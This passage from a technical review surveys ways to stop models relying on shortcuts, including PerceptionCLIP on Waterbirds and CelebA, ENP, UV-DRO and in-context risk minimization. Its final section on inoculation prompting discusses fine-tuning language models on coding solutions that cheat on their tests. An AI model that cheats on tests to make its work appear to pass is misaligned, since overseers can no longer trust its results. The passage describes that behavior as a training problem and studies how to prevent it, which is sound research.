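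That remainder need not favor the right class. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) splits each text embedding into an object part, a scene part and an interaction between them. It shows that CLIP's training enlarges the interaction for objects and scenes that occur together unusually often. "Waterbird, on water" is such a pair, so the interaction could strengthen the shortcut instead of correcting it.

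Normalization could help, but it could also cause new errors. The embeddings of "waterbird" and "on water" probably point in similar directions, because the phrases share a topic. Their sum would then be longer than the sum for "landbird" and "on water", and rescaling would reduce its score more. Suppose each separate embedding has a length of 1, "waterbird" and "on water" have a similarity of 0.5, and "landbird" and "on water" have a similarity of 0. The sums have lengths of √3 = 1.73 and √2 = 1.41. If the image scores 25 on "on water", normalization changes the totals from 54 for the waterbird and 53 for the landbird to 31.2 and 37.5, so the landbird scores higher. But these lengths depend only on the text, so the same rescaling applies to every image. A picture of a duck on a lake that scores 31 on "waterbird", 26 on "landbird" and 25 on "on water" would end up with 32.3 for the waterbird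 and 36.1 for the landbird, and the duck would be misclassified.

Peng and colleagues give a causal explanation for the benefit of describing the setting. When a prompt names only the object, CLIP in effect averages over the scenes that the image might show, and each scene favors the classes that often occur in it. Naming the correct scene fixes it at one value and blocks this influence. However, PerceptionCLIP's last formula is also an average over scenes. By the law of total probability, a model with consistent probabilities would give the same answer with or without that formula. The two answers in the worked example, 27% and 72%, differ only because the scores for the short and long descriptions are inconsistent with each other. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the longer descriptions give better answers.

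### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

An and colleagues tested four versions of CLIP, which differ in the network that processes the image. One uses ResNet-50. The others use vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are "base"-size networks with patches 32 and 16 pixels wide, and ViT-L/14 is a larger network with patches 14 pixels wide. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The longer list adds nine values, including "in forest", "on beach" and "on a branch", to the original two.

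| Version of CLIP | No setting | Two backgrounds | Longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 35.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.3% | 66.1% | 60.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.8% | 16.1% | 41.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.6% | 44.9% | 61.1% |

Listing two backgrounds improved one version of CLIP by 19 points, made another worse by 11, and hardly changed the other two. The longer list improved all four by 13 to 20 points, but for ViT-B/32 it helped less than the shorter list and reduced average accuracy from 87.3% to 78.6%.

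These figures come from the Waterbirds training images. CLIP was not trained on them for this task, so testing it on them gave it no unfair advantage, but only 56 of the images show waterbirds on land. The drop for ViT-B/16 was therefore six birds, from 15 correct to 9, and the longer list raised the number correct to 23.

The group sizes also show that the two nearly equal figures for ViT-L/14 describe different groups. Without a setting, the model recognized 25 of the 56 waterbirds on land (44.6%). With two backgrounds, only waterbirds on water, with 475 of 1,057 correct, fit both a worst-group accuracy of 44.94% and an average accuracy of 86.44%. Describing the background must have helped at least slightly with waterbirds on land, but it also made CLIP misclassify more than half of the waterbirds in their usual setting. Waterbirds on water were still the worst group with the longer list.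 Normalization would produce this pattern, although other explanations are possible.

The table may also somewhat overstate the method's performance, because An and colleagues tried temperatures of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the best result for each dataset. A user without labeled images could not choose the temperature this way, or know whether the short or the long list of backgrounds would work better. An and colleagues report that a temperature of 1 also gives relatively good results.

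On CelebA, where CLIP had to tell blond hair from dark hair, the contextual attributes were gender, age and race. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Version of CLIP | No attributes | Gender | Gender and age | Gender, age and race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.9% | 80.4% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 76.7% | 78.1% | 75.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 62.0% | 65.1% | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 77.4% | 74.3% | 79.1% | 80.8% |

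Gender and age together improved every version by 2 to 11 points. Naming only gender, the known shortcut, made ViT-L/14 worse. Its average accuracy also fell, from 87.0% without attributes to 80.3% with gender and 83.0% with all three. These tests used the CelebA training images too, but the smallest group there has 1,387 faces, so chance matters much less than on Waterbirds.

### ImageNet and other collections

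Describing the setting can also help when there is no particular shortcut to correct. With ViT-B/16, the plain template gave 66.7% accuracy on ImageNet and the 80 templates gave 68.3%. PerceptionCLIP reached 68.0% with background alone and 68.8% with its three most useful attributes. The improvement over the plain template was larger on two other datasets. Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 78.4% on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions such as cartoons and sculptures, and from 47.8% to 51.4% on ImageNet-A, which contains difficult photographs. On both, PerceptionCLIP was only about one point better than the 80 templates.

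The most useful attributes depended on the images. For ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, the drawing tool mattered more than the background, which supports the idea that the prompt should describe how an image was made. On satellite photographs, a template that mentioned satellites raised accuracy from 51.4% to 54.9%, and adding the image's source and condition raised it to 59.2%. On photographs of food, adding attributes raised accuracy by only half a point. On ImageNet, replacing the attributes with random text still produced part of the gain, so the meaning of the words does not account for all of it.

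An and colleagues acknowledge that two synonyms for the same attribute can produce noticeably different results in CLIP, and that someone has to choose the attributes and their values. The number of descriptions also grows quickly as attributes are added. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and An and colleagues list three orientations, four backgrounds, nine levels of quality and three kinds of lighting, so covering every combination takes 324,000 embeddings. CLIP needs to compute them only once, but the user has to store them all.

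GPT-4 can help list the attributes. For the satellite photographs, An and colleagues gave it about 200 captions of similar images and asked it to propose attributes. These led to about the same accuracy as attributes chosen by hand, though some of its suggestions were inappropriate, such as "hurricane" and "fortress". These lists still depend on a person or model thinking of the right attribute. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find associations that nobody has listed.

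### Tests by other researchers

Peng and colleagues reran PerceptionCLIP to compare it with their own method. They used CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of over two billion images and captions. They tested on the Waterbirds test set, where the smallest groups have 642 images each, so a few images affect the results less. The table gives worst-group accuracy and adds a larger network, ViT-H/14. The last column shows the version of Peng and colleagues' method that takes alternative backgrounds from other test images.

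| Version of CLIP | No setting | PerceptionCLIP, broad descriptions | PerceptionCLIP, finer descriptions | Peng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 34.6% | 57.3% | 46.1% | 71.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.9% | 55.5% | 66.7% | 82.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 52.5% | 70.7% | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 41.3% | 45.0% | 66.8% | 67.5% |

PerceptionCLIP improved worst-group accuracy in all eight comparisons, by between 4 and 26 points. This is better evidence for the method than the original Waterbirds results, especially because it comes from researchers promoting a competing method. As in the original tests, broad descriptions worked better for ViT-B/32 and finer ones for the larger networks. Average accuracy also rose in seven of the eight comparisons, partly because the test set has balanced backgrounds, so the shortcut no longer helps.

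The results on UrbanCars were less encouraging. Each image shows a car from an urban or country class, with a background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, that usually match the class. When only the background was wrong for the class, broad descriptions raised the accuracy of all four networks. ViT-L/14 improved from 32.8% to 45.6%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. When only the extra object was wrong, accuracy fell for all four, including from 73.6% to 64.8% for ViT-L/14. Describing the background apparently made the networks more easily misled by the extra object.

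The precision of the description also matters. In a test by Peng and colleagues, CLIP misidentified the animals in pictures of an albatross in a forest and a tabby cat in the ocean when the prompt named only the animal. It identified both correctly when the prompt described the scene in detail, with phrases such as "in the ocean with gentle waves". Vague phrases such as "with trees" and "in water" helped only somewhat, and wrong descriptions could make matters worse. Two pictures are too few to show how common this is, but Peng and colleagues use the results to argue against relying on prompts, because a user would need an accurate description of every scene and the text encoder has its own biases.

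Their alternative works on the image, using the class names to estimate which patches show the object and which show the background. It subtracts the background's contribution to each class score, then combines the object's embedding with embeddings of other backgrounds to test whether the prediction would stay the same in other settings. These backgrounds can come from a collection of photographs, from other images in the test, or from 400 scene descriptions written by a language model. The descriptions do not have to match the image.

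This method did better than PerceptionCLIP on Waterbirds with all four networks, though by only one point with ViT-H/14. The margins may be somewhat inflated, because Peng and colleagues adjusted the number of substitute backgrounds for each network and reported the best round of each experiment. On the UrbanCars images with the wrong background, PerceptionCLIP with broad descriptions did better with ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14.

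### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Some later methods keep the idea of scoring classes and settings together. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, combine it with example images. They found that CLIP's embeddings of landbirds on water were closer on average to "a photo of a waterbird" than those of actual waterbirds on land, according to a measure that takes account of how each group is spread out. Their method therefore checks whether an image resembles known members of a group before trusting the match between image and text:

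corrected score = *s*(*y*, *z*) / (*D* + *ε*)^*λ*.

Here *D* compares the image's distance from its nearest examples in the group with the distances between those examples and their own neighbors. It is about 1 for a typical member and larger for an outlier. *λ* controls the strength of the correction, and *ε*, a tiny number, prevents division by zero. Suppose an image of a landbird on water scores 31 as "waterbird with water" and 30 as "landbird with water". The image is an outlier among the waterbirds, with *D* = 1.3, but typical of the landbirds, with *D* = 1. With *λ* = 1, the scores become 23.8 and 30, so the prediction changes from "waterbird" to "landbird".

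Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report consistent improvements in worst-group and average accuracy. They call the method zero-shot because it does not change CLIP's weights, but unlike PerceptionCLIP, it needs a small set of reference images with class labels. One version also needs background labels for these images, while another uses CLIP to infer the backgrounds from text, much as PerceptionCLIP does in its first step.

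*Training-Free Test-Time Adaptation with Brownian Distance Covariance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) automates the choice of words, so nobody has to draw up a separate list for each dataset. It starts with 2,000 phrases for common materials, patterns, colors, backgrounds and other attributes, selects the ones that best match each image, and inserts them into the template "a {attributes} photo of a {class}". But selecting only the best matches gives up some of the protection against CLIP's mistakes that PerceptionCLIP gets by averaging over settings.

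Other researchers try to reduce the background's influence without describing it in the prompt. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023) introduced ROBOSHOT, which uses a language model to identify features likely to mislead, then adjusts the embeddings based on its answers. The paper compares this method with prompts that name the spurious feature, and notes that someone must already know the feature to write such prompts. *SegDebias* (2025) corrects CLIP at test time by segmenting the image into regions. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) changes CLIP's image encoder so that its embeddings depend less on the background. Because this could make the encoder worse at recognizing scenes, the paper tests it on scene classification as well as on Waterbirds.

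A description can improve a model's accuracy without reducing its reliance on a shortcut. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested CLIP on fruit and vegetables in unusual colors, such as a yellow eggplant, which CLIP tends to confuse with a lemon. Ordinary zero-shot accuracy was 81.0% on a standard test set and 51.3% on the unusual colors. Prompts that included attributes found in images raised these figures to 85.6% and 55.1%, but the gap between them stayed at about 30 points.

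## The view that context should decide which features to trust

Methods that remove a shortcut or mark it as irrelevant usually treat a feature the same way in every example. Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, argue that many features are spurious only in some contexts, so they do not fit a fixed list of spurious features. Their main example is a self-driving car that can measure the speed of the car in the next lane. If that car runs a red light, the self-driving car should not follow it. If it slows down to turn left, a self-driving car going straight should carry on. But if it brakes at a crosswalk, the self-driving car should stop too, because the other driver may have seen a pedestrian that the self-driving car cannot see.

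Ghosal and colleagues call these different "contexts", but "situation" avoids confusion with added context.

Suppose, for illustration, that on the open road the car's own cameras are right 95% of the time about whether to stop, and the next car's braking is right 60% of the time. At crosswalks, where the next car may block the view, the figures are reversed. A model that gives each cue a fixed weight follows the one with the larger weight whenever they disagree, so it is right 95% of the time in one situation and 60% in the other. A model that switches to the more reliable cue is right 95% of the time in both. If it misjudges the situation 10% of the time, independently of its other errors, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%, still far above the 60% that any fixed weights give in their worse situation.

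The same argument applies to backgrounds. When a bird is blurred or partly hidden, the lake behind it may be better evidence of what kind of bird it is than the bird itself.

### Predicting which features to use

Ghosal and colleagues propose Explicit Non-spurious feature Prediction (ENP), a two-stage method. For a small share of the training examples, a person records which features a good model should rely on. The first stage trains a model *g* on these records to predict *g*(*x*), the set of features to trust for input *x*. The second stage trains the model that makes the final prediction, *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)), using the human records where they exist and the output of *g* elsewhere. To stop *f* from using the remaining features, the method replaces their values with noise or zeros during both training and deployment.

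Like the explanation penalty of Ross and colleagues, ENP needs people to identify the relevant evidence. But it changes the inputs instead of penalizing gradients, because Ghosal and colleagues consider saliency methods too fragile. They also ask people about features rather than situations. A driver can easily say that the braking car matters in a particular scene, but would have trouble dividing all driving into distinct situations.

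They analyze a simple case with two situations, one common and one rare. One feature predicts the label equally well in both. Another predicts it better in the common situation but tends to indicate the wrong label in the rare one. Among linear models, IRM uses only the first feature and so loses accuracy in the common situation. Group DRO does the same, even when it is given labels for the situations. Ordinary training relies on the second feature and, if the rare situation is rare enough, does worse than guessing there.

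With unlimited data, a separate model for each situation would be ideal, but the model for the rare situation can learn only from examples of that situation, which are few. If the common situation makes up a share *p* of the data, the bound on that model's error is about 1/√(1 − *p*) times the bound for ENP, or 10 times when *p* is 99%. ENP's advantage depends on the first stage being easy to learn, so splitting the task would not help if recognizing a crosswalk were as hard as driving.

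Ghosal and colleagues blurred and cropped the bird in about 5% of Waterbirds images, then measured worst-group accuracy with clear and damaged images in separate groups. Ordinary training scored 67%, while Group DRO with its usual groups scored 60%. Group DRO does far better than ordinary training on the original Waterbirds, so this reversal is good evidence against a fixed list. ENP scored 72.8% with annotations for 10% of the training images.

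A version of Group DRO that also had a label for the damage in every training image reached 73%, so on this test ENP needed less annotation but was no more accurate. A version of ENP that was given labels for which images were damaged also reached 73%, so recognizing damage better would have added almost nothing. One likely reason is that an image of a blurred waterbird on land contains little good evidence of any kind.

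ENP did better in MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car has to climb a slope. The right action at each point depends on whether the car is moving up or down. A model that learns by imitating an expert tends to copy its own previous action, which is normally a shortcut. Ghosal and colleagues added noise to the car's speed reading on part of the slope, which made the previous action useful there for inferring the car's direction. The average reward was −194 for a model that always had access to the previous action and −170.4 for one that never did (closer to zero is better). ENP scored −139.5, again with 10% of the data annotated, while Group DRO scored −188.3 even with full labels for the noise.

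The third test used real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in which people had already marked the road users that a human driver would ignore. Models had to predict the self-driving vehicle's path after the researchers deleted every road user marked as irrelevant, which should not change a good prediction. The average gap between predicted and actual paths was 0.817 after ordinary training, 0.801 when the researchers also trained on human-annotated scenes with the irrelevant road users deleted, and 0.774 with ENP, about 5% lower than with ordinary training. The first stage judged 84.9% of road users correctly. The test favors ENP somewhat, since its training also consisted of scenes with road users deleted. The researchers could not test Group DRO because nobody had a list of the situations.

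### Asking people about variables missing from the data

Sometimes the data omit the fact that determines whether a feature is reliable. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) give an example in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*. Obesity predicts heart disease in the general population. Smokers tend to be thinner but have more heart disease, so a model that relies on obesity could fail at a rehabilitation center full of recent smokers. If the records don't mention smoking, no method can group the patients by whether they smoke.

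In symbols, *x* is what the records contain, *y* is the label and *c* is the missing variable. The relation between *x* and *y* changes from one place to another, but the relation that includes *c* stays the same:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) in training = *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) in use.

Srivastava and colleagues ask people to guess *c* for each training example. An annotator sees the input and the label and writes, in ordinary words, what else might explain the label. For a thin patient with heart disease, the annotator might write that the patient smokes. The patient example is an illustration, and their experiments used images of digits and records of police stops.

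Their method, UV-DRO (distributionally robust optimization over unmeasured variables), then minimizes the loss in the worst subpopulation:

minimize over *θ*: max over *Q* of the average, over (*x*, *c*) in *Q*, of E[ℓ(*θ*; (*x*, *y*)) | *x*, *c*],

where *Q* can be any subpopulation that people could define by *x* and *c* and that makes up at least a set share of the training data. The inner average, E, covers all labels that occur with the same *x* and *c*. Without it, the worst subpopulation would simply be the examples the model gets wrong. For a model with 90% accuracy and a minimum share of 10%, that group would have 0% accuracy however sensible the model's features were. Two people seldom describe the same thing in identical words, so the method turns each description into a list of numbers and treats examples with similar inputs and descriptions as neighbors.

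In the digit test, each of 4,000 training images had a 10% chance of being upside down and a 10% chance of being partly covered. All the test images were upside down. Annotators answered the question "What transformation do you think happened to the image?" without knowing which transformations were possible. A linear classifier with ordinary training reached 43% accuracy on the test images. UV-DRO reached 48% with the annotations and 52% with the true transformations. When the researchers shuffled the annotations among the images, accuracy fell to 42%, so the gain came from what the annotators had written.

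The police data covered stops in New York City from 2003 to 2014. The model had to predict whether a stop led to an arrest from facts such as "furtive movements". In the training data, 80% of the stops were in Manhattan and 20% in Brooklyn, while all of the test stops were in Brooklyn. Annotators, who were not asked about location, wrote what they thought had led to the stop and to the arrest or release, and often mentioned racism or drug dealing. With these annotations, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 62%, a little under half of the gain from using the true location.

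Srivastava and colleagues argue that the annotations contained information about location that the police records lacked. A model could tell Brooklyn from Manhattan 61.3% of the time from the recorded facts and 64.8% of the time with the annotations added. But the annotators had seen whether each stop led to an arrest, and adding that fact alone to the records gave 65.9%, so the comparison does not show that the annotators contributed any information about location beyond what the arrest outcome provides. Shuffled annotations gave no gain over ordinary training here either, which is better evidence that the annotators contributed something useful.

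Annotators have to see the label, because a guess at *c* based on *x* alone adds no information beyond *x*. In a simulation, UV-DRO stopped working when the researchers generated *c* without using the label. For the same reason, nobody can supply *c* for a new patient whose diagnosis is unknown, so the trained model never receives *c* and applies the same rule to everyone. In the heart example, the model would learn to rely less on obesity, but it could not use a different rule for smokers, whereas ENP can change which features it uses at a crosswalk.

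### Learning from other inputs in the same environment

ENP and UV-DRO both depend on people to say what matters in each example. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) instead let a model infer the environment from other inputs. One of them, David Lopez-Paz, helped propose IRM. They suggest that IRM and similar methods fall short because they discard information about the environment that the model needs.

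Their method is in-context risk minimization (ICRM). Each training step selects one environment, such as one writer, and draws a sequence of examples from it. The model predicts each label from the current input and the inputs that came before it, without their labels:

minimize over *h*: Σⱼ ℓ(*h*(*x*ⱼ; *x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ₋₁), *y*ⱼ).

The model *h* is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which can give each earlier input a different amount of influence on the current prediction. Given a new writer's characters, the trained model classifies the first with no context, the second with one earlier character as context, and so on. Its weights do not change, and the characters need no labels. In-context learning in language models often uses labeled examples, so ICRM works with less information than a typical prompt supplies.

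Gupta and colleagues prove two main results about an ideal version of this model. They call the first "zoom-out". With no earlier inputs, the ideal model is the same as the one that ordinary training aims for:

*h*(*x*; ∅) = *h*_ERM(*x*).

The second is "zoom-in". Let *H*(*Y* | *X*) be the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known, which is also the lowest average loss any model can reach from the input alone. As the number *t* of earlier inputs *C* grows,

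*H*(*Y* | *X*, *C*ₜ) → *H*(*Y* | *X*, *E*),

where *E* is the environment. In the limit, the model does as well as if somebody had told it which environment it was in. This requires that enough unlabelled inputs reveal whatever about the environment matters for the prediction. The possible gain over ordinary training is *H*(*Y* | *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *E*), so there is none if the environment says nothing about the label beyond what the input says. Under stronger assumptions, even one earlier input helps, and every further one helps more.

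These results concern environments like those in training. For new ones, Gupta and colleagues assume that each class forms a bell-shaped cluster, and prove that some in-context method makes the best possible predictions if the new environment is closer to a training environment than to any training environment with its two classes swapped. To see why this condition matters, suppose there is a single feature that averages −1 for landbirds and +1 for waterbirds in training, and that the two classes have equal numbers and equal spread. If the averages in a new environment are −1.5 and +0.5, the model can still tell which cluster is which. If they are +1 for landbirds and −1 for waterbirds, the unlabelled inputs look exactly like the training data, and the model will get most birds wrong however many it has seen.

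### A regression with environment averages

One of the paper's examples shows how more information can do the work of removal. The label depends on one feature of the individual and on an average over the environment:

*y* = *a* · *x*₁ + *b* · (environment mean of *x*₂) + noise.

Suppose each environment is a school and *y* is a student's exam score. *x*₁ is how much more the student studies than the school's average, and *x*₂ is the student's family income. The school's average family income affects scores because it pays for better teaching, but a student's own family income has no effect. Let *a* = *b* = 1. Within each school, *x*₁ has a mean of 0, both features have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The schools' average incomes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

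An ordinary regression on *x*₁ and *x*₂ pools all the students. Gupta and colleagues derive the weight it gives to *x*₁:

*a* − [cov(*x*₁, *x*₂) · *b* · *m*] / [var(*x*₁) · (var(*x*₂) + *m*) − cov(*x*₁, *x*₂)²],

where *m* is the average square of the environment means, here 1, and the variances and covariance are those within a school. With the numbers above, this is

1 − (0.5 × 1 × 1) / (1 × (1 + 1) − 0.25) = 1 − 0.5/1.75 = 0.71.

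A student's own income has no effect, but the regression gives *x*₂ a weight of 0.57 because income is a clue to which school the student attends. Students who study more also tend to have higher incomes, so the regression attributes some of the effect of studying to income.

Once the regression also has the school's average income, it gives *x*₁ a weight of 1 and *x*₂ a weight of 0. The spurious feature drops out without anybody having identified it. Simply deleting *x*₂ would also restore the weight of 1, but at a cost:

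| Information used | Weight on *x*₁ | Average squared error, beyond the noise |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ and *x*₂ | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1.00 |
| *x*₁ and the average income of 25 earlier students | 1 | 0.04 |
| *x*₁ and the school's true average income | 1 | 0 |

Removing *x*₂ more than doubles the error in familiar conditions, because *x*₂ is the only clue to the school. Removing it could still be the better choice in a very different school. Gupta and colleagues show that the ordinary regression's error grows with the variance of *x*₁ in the new environment. With these numbers and the covariance unchanged, the ordinary regression does worse than removing *x*₂ only if that variance exceeds 8.

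The third row shows what unlabelled inputs can contribute. The average of *n* earlier incomes estimates the true average with a squared error of 1/*n*, so three earlier students are enough for it to beat the ordinary regression. In the paper's example, however, the model receives the true averages directly, so it does not have to discover that average income is the relevant fact about a school, which is the hard part of ICRM's task.

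### Results on new writers and hospitals

Gupta and colleagues presented the paper at the ICLR conference in 2024. The figures here are from the September 2023 version. The main test uses FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, with each writer as an environment. The model was trained on 262 writers and tested on 35 others. One person's "1" may look like another's "l", so other characters by the same writer can show which one was meant.

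With no earlier characters, ICRM's average accuracy was 78.7%, slightly below the 79.3% of ordinary training. It rose to 87.2% with 25 earlier characters and 87.8% with 100. For the writer on whom the model did worst, accuracy rose from 59.8% with no earlier characters to 70.6% with 100, compared with 59.0% for ordinary training. An identical transformer trained without earlier characters averaged only 77.4%, so the type of network does not explain the gain.

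The table compares ordinary training with ICRM on all four datasets. The ICRM results use 100 earlier inputs. Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumors, has only one test hospital, so its worst and average figures are the same.

| Dataset | Environment | ERM, average | ICRM, average | ERM, worst | ICRM, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Writer | 79.3% | 87.8% | 59.0% | 70.6% |
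| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit | 94.2% | 96.2% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | Type of image damage | 31.8% | 39.2% | 9.5% | 19.4% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 68.6% | 90.8% | 68.6% | 90.8% |

ICRM did better on every dataset. On the last two, however, nearly all of the gain appeared even when the model had no earlier inputs, so adapting to the new environment cannot have caused that part of the gain.

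The FEMNIST results are convincing evidence that a model can use unlabelled examples to adapt to a new writer, but they are weaker evidence about shortcuts. Nobody built a misleading cue into these datasets, as Sagawa and colleagues did with the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and "worst" here refers to a whole environment, such as one writer, rather than a group within it. The claim that more information makes a model drop a spurious feature is supported mainly by the regression example and the theory around it.

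### When other examples help

*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) studies when access to other inputs from the same environment helps a model. It examines marginal transfer learning, which condenses a set of unlabelled inputs into one summary and gives it to the model along with the input to classify. ICRM differs mainly in that the model receives each earlier input separately.

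They state their conditions with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If *S* is the set of other inputs, then *S* helps only if *I*(*S*; *Y* | *X*) > 0, meaning that it reveals something about the label that the input itself does not. Müller and colleagues prove that this is impossible unless two other conditions hold:

*I*(*E*; *S* | *X*) > 0

*I*(*Y*; *E* | *X*) > 0

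The first condition is that the other inputs must reveal something about the environment that the single input does not. Suppose hospitals use different brands of MRI scanner, and each brand leaves a recognizable pattern at the edge of the image. One scan then identifies the brand, so more scans from the same hospital add nothing.

The other condition is that the label must still depend on the environment once the input is known. This fails under covariate shift, where environments differ only in which inputs are common. For example, a hospital with older patients does not need a different rule if every scan means the same thing there as elsewhere. The condition is also sufficient when the other inputs completely identify the environment.

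FEMNIST appears to meet both conditions, because one character seldom identifies its writer, and the writer affects what an ambiguous character means. Müller and colleagues also constructed data with five environments, where *y* rises with *x* in each environment but falls with *x* when all five are pooled. Adding a summary of other inputs greatly improved predictions on this data, including in an environment left out of training.

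Two standard image collections do not meet the conditions. PACS contains photographs, cartoons, sketches and art, and a single image is enough to identify its type. In OfficeHome, a single image does not always reveal the environment, but even giving the model this information did not help it recognize the object. As predicted, giving the model other images did not help on either collection.

A developer can check both conditions before building anything complex by training one model to predict the environment with and without other inputs, and another to predict the label with and without the environment's name. These checks can mislead, because a weak model may fail to use information that is there, or may appear to gain from the environment's name only because it has not learned the input well.

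### Adapting to a harmful correlation

According to the zoom-in result, in-context learners make the best predictions for the current environment, but those predictions may depend on a shortcut. Gupta and colleagues warn that researchers must still ensure that these learners do not "zoom in" on toxic correlations that predict well in certain environments.

The two environments used earlier to explain IRM show the danger. A model trained with IRM would ignore the background and be right 90% of the time in both. A model that adapts perfectly would follow the background in the first environment, where the background is right 95% of the time, and the core feature in the second. But in the first environment it would misclassify every example with a misleading background, whereas the IRM model would get 90% of them right.

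In a hospital where most patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, a model that adapted in this way would learn to rely on the drain. Its average accuracy would rise, but it would miss more of the untreated patients. More X-rays from the same hospital would strengthen this reliance. Supporters of removal and supporters of adaptation can therefore agree on all of these figures and still disagree, because they are trying to protect different patients.

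Müller and colleagues propose a partial safeguard, which is to stop adapting when an environment looks unfamiliar. They tested it on Colored MNIST, where the shape of a digit gives the right label 75% of the time. The background color gives the right label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in a third environment. Their method compares a summary of the new images with the training summaries. If even the nearest training summaries are far away, it switches from the ordinary model to one that uses only shape.

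| Model | Familiar environments | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Shape only | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Switching, based on a set of images | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Switching, based on one image | 84.0% | 14.0% |

Given a set of images, the method kept nearly all of the benefit of using color in familiar environments and avoided almost all of the harm in the new one. A single image was not enough, because a digit on an unexpected background could come from any of the three environments. But Müller and colleagues assumed a shape-only model was already available, so someone still has to remove the shortcut first. Switching also would not protect the patients without drains, because their hospital is a familiar environment.

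Recognizing an unfamiliar environment is also easier than adapting to it. The same researchers trained a model to predict bicycle rentals from the weather in every season except winter. Its average squared error in winter was 5.7 with other inputs as context and 6.08 without them, compared with about 2 in the seasons it had trained on. But the summaries distinguished winter from the other seasons perfectly, so a company could at least have known not to trust the winter forecast. Single inputs did little better than chance at identifying winter.

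*Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper that does not test ICRM, identifies another limit. It considers a model that receives labelled examples from a database, selected for their similarity to the case at hand. If the same input tends to have different labels in the database and in the place of use, no method using only the database can always avoid the resulting error. A hospital could retrieve the most similar X-rays from another hospital's archive, with correct diagnoses attached, and still get a misleading answer if a drain or a metal token means something different at the other hospital.

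## The view that the shortcut should be named in the training instructions

PerceptionCLIP and ICRM give a model extra information each time it makes a prediction, while inoculation prompting does so only during training. The developer adds a sentence describing or requesting the shortcut to the training prompts, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the sentence after training.

Two teams developed the idea separately and published it in October 2025 under the same title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) worked mostly with small open models, while Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both teams studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on prompts paired with the answers it should give.

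The argument concerns datasets whose answers combine a useful skill with an unwanted behavior. Suppose a developer wants a model to learn programming from solutions that all cheat on their tests, and rewriting the solutions would be expensive. Wichers and colleagues instead rewrite the request so that it asks for cheating. If the model could already follow that instruction before training, it needs to change little to match the cheating in the examples. Without the added request, it can match them only by becoming more likely to cheat unasked.

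### The restaurant reviews

The experiment closest to Waterbirds used restaurant reviews from the public CEBaB collection. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to rate the sentiment of each review from 0 to 4. The prompt also listed the topics each review mentioned, such as food, service or ambiance. For example, one training review that calls the sushi disgusting has the topics "food, service" and the answer 0. The researchers selected the training data so that every review mentioning ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this correlation in the test reviews.

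Every training review fits this shortcut, so Group DRO and Just Train Twice would have no exceptions to learn from. The shortcut can't fully determine the rating, because a mention of ambiance does not distinguish a 3 from a 4. But a model that relies on it will predict ratings at the wrong end of the scale on the test reviews.

Wichers and colleagues tried six inoculation prompts and averaged the results over at least ten training runs. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, measured against a model trained on reviews without the correlation. The worst still did substantially better than leaving the training prompts unchanged and adding a reminder at test time that reviews in any category can have any rating. The inoculated models were also much more accurate than the original Llama model, so they had learned something useful from the skewed reviews.

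Describing the shortcut ("Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews") led to higher accuracy than an instruction to give those reviews higher ratings. The description is a true statement about the training set. Mentioning that ambiance was a listed category also helped, while stating the exact ratings was slightly worse.

The category labels made the shortcut unusually easy to describe and learn. In another version, the researchers removed the labels and made food the misleading topic. Inoculation prompting again did significantly better than the alternatives, which is stronger evidence that it could work on ordinary text.

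### Choosing the instruction

Wichers and colleagues expected inoculation prompts to work best when they most strongly produce the unwanted behaviour before training. For the reviews, they gave each prompt to the original model and scored it as the model's accuracy on reviews that fit the shortcut minus its accuracy on reviews that reverse it. A prompt under which the model got 80% of the fitting reviews right and 50% of the reversed ones would score 30 points. This score had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after training.

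The rule is useful because a developer can compare many prompts without a training run for each. But the correlation of 0.90 comes from only six inoculation prompts and a few neutral or unrelated ones, and the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts could explain much of it. Calculating the score also requires labelled reviews that reverse the shortcut, which a developer may not have if the data contain no exceptions.

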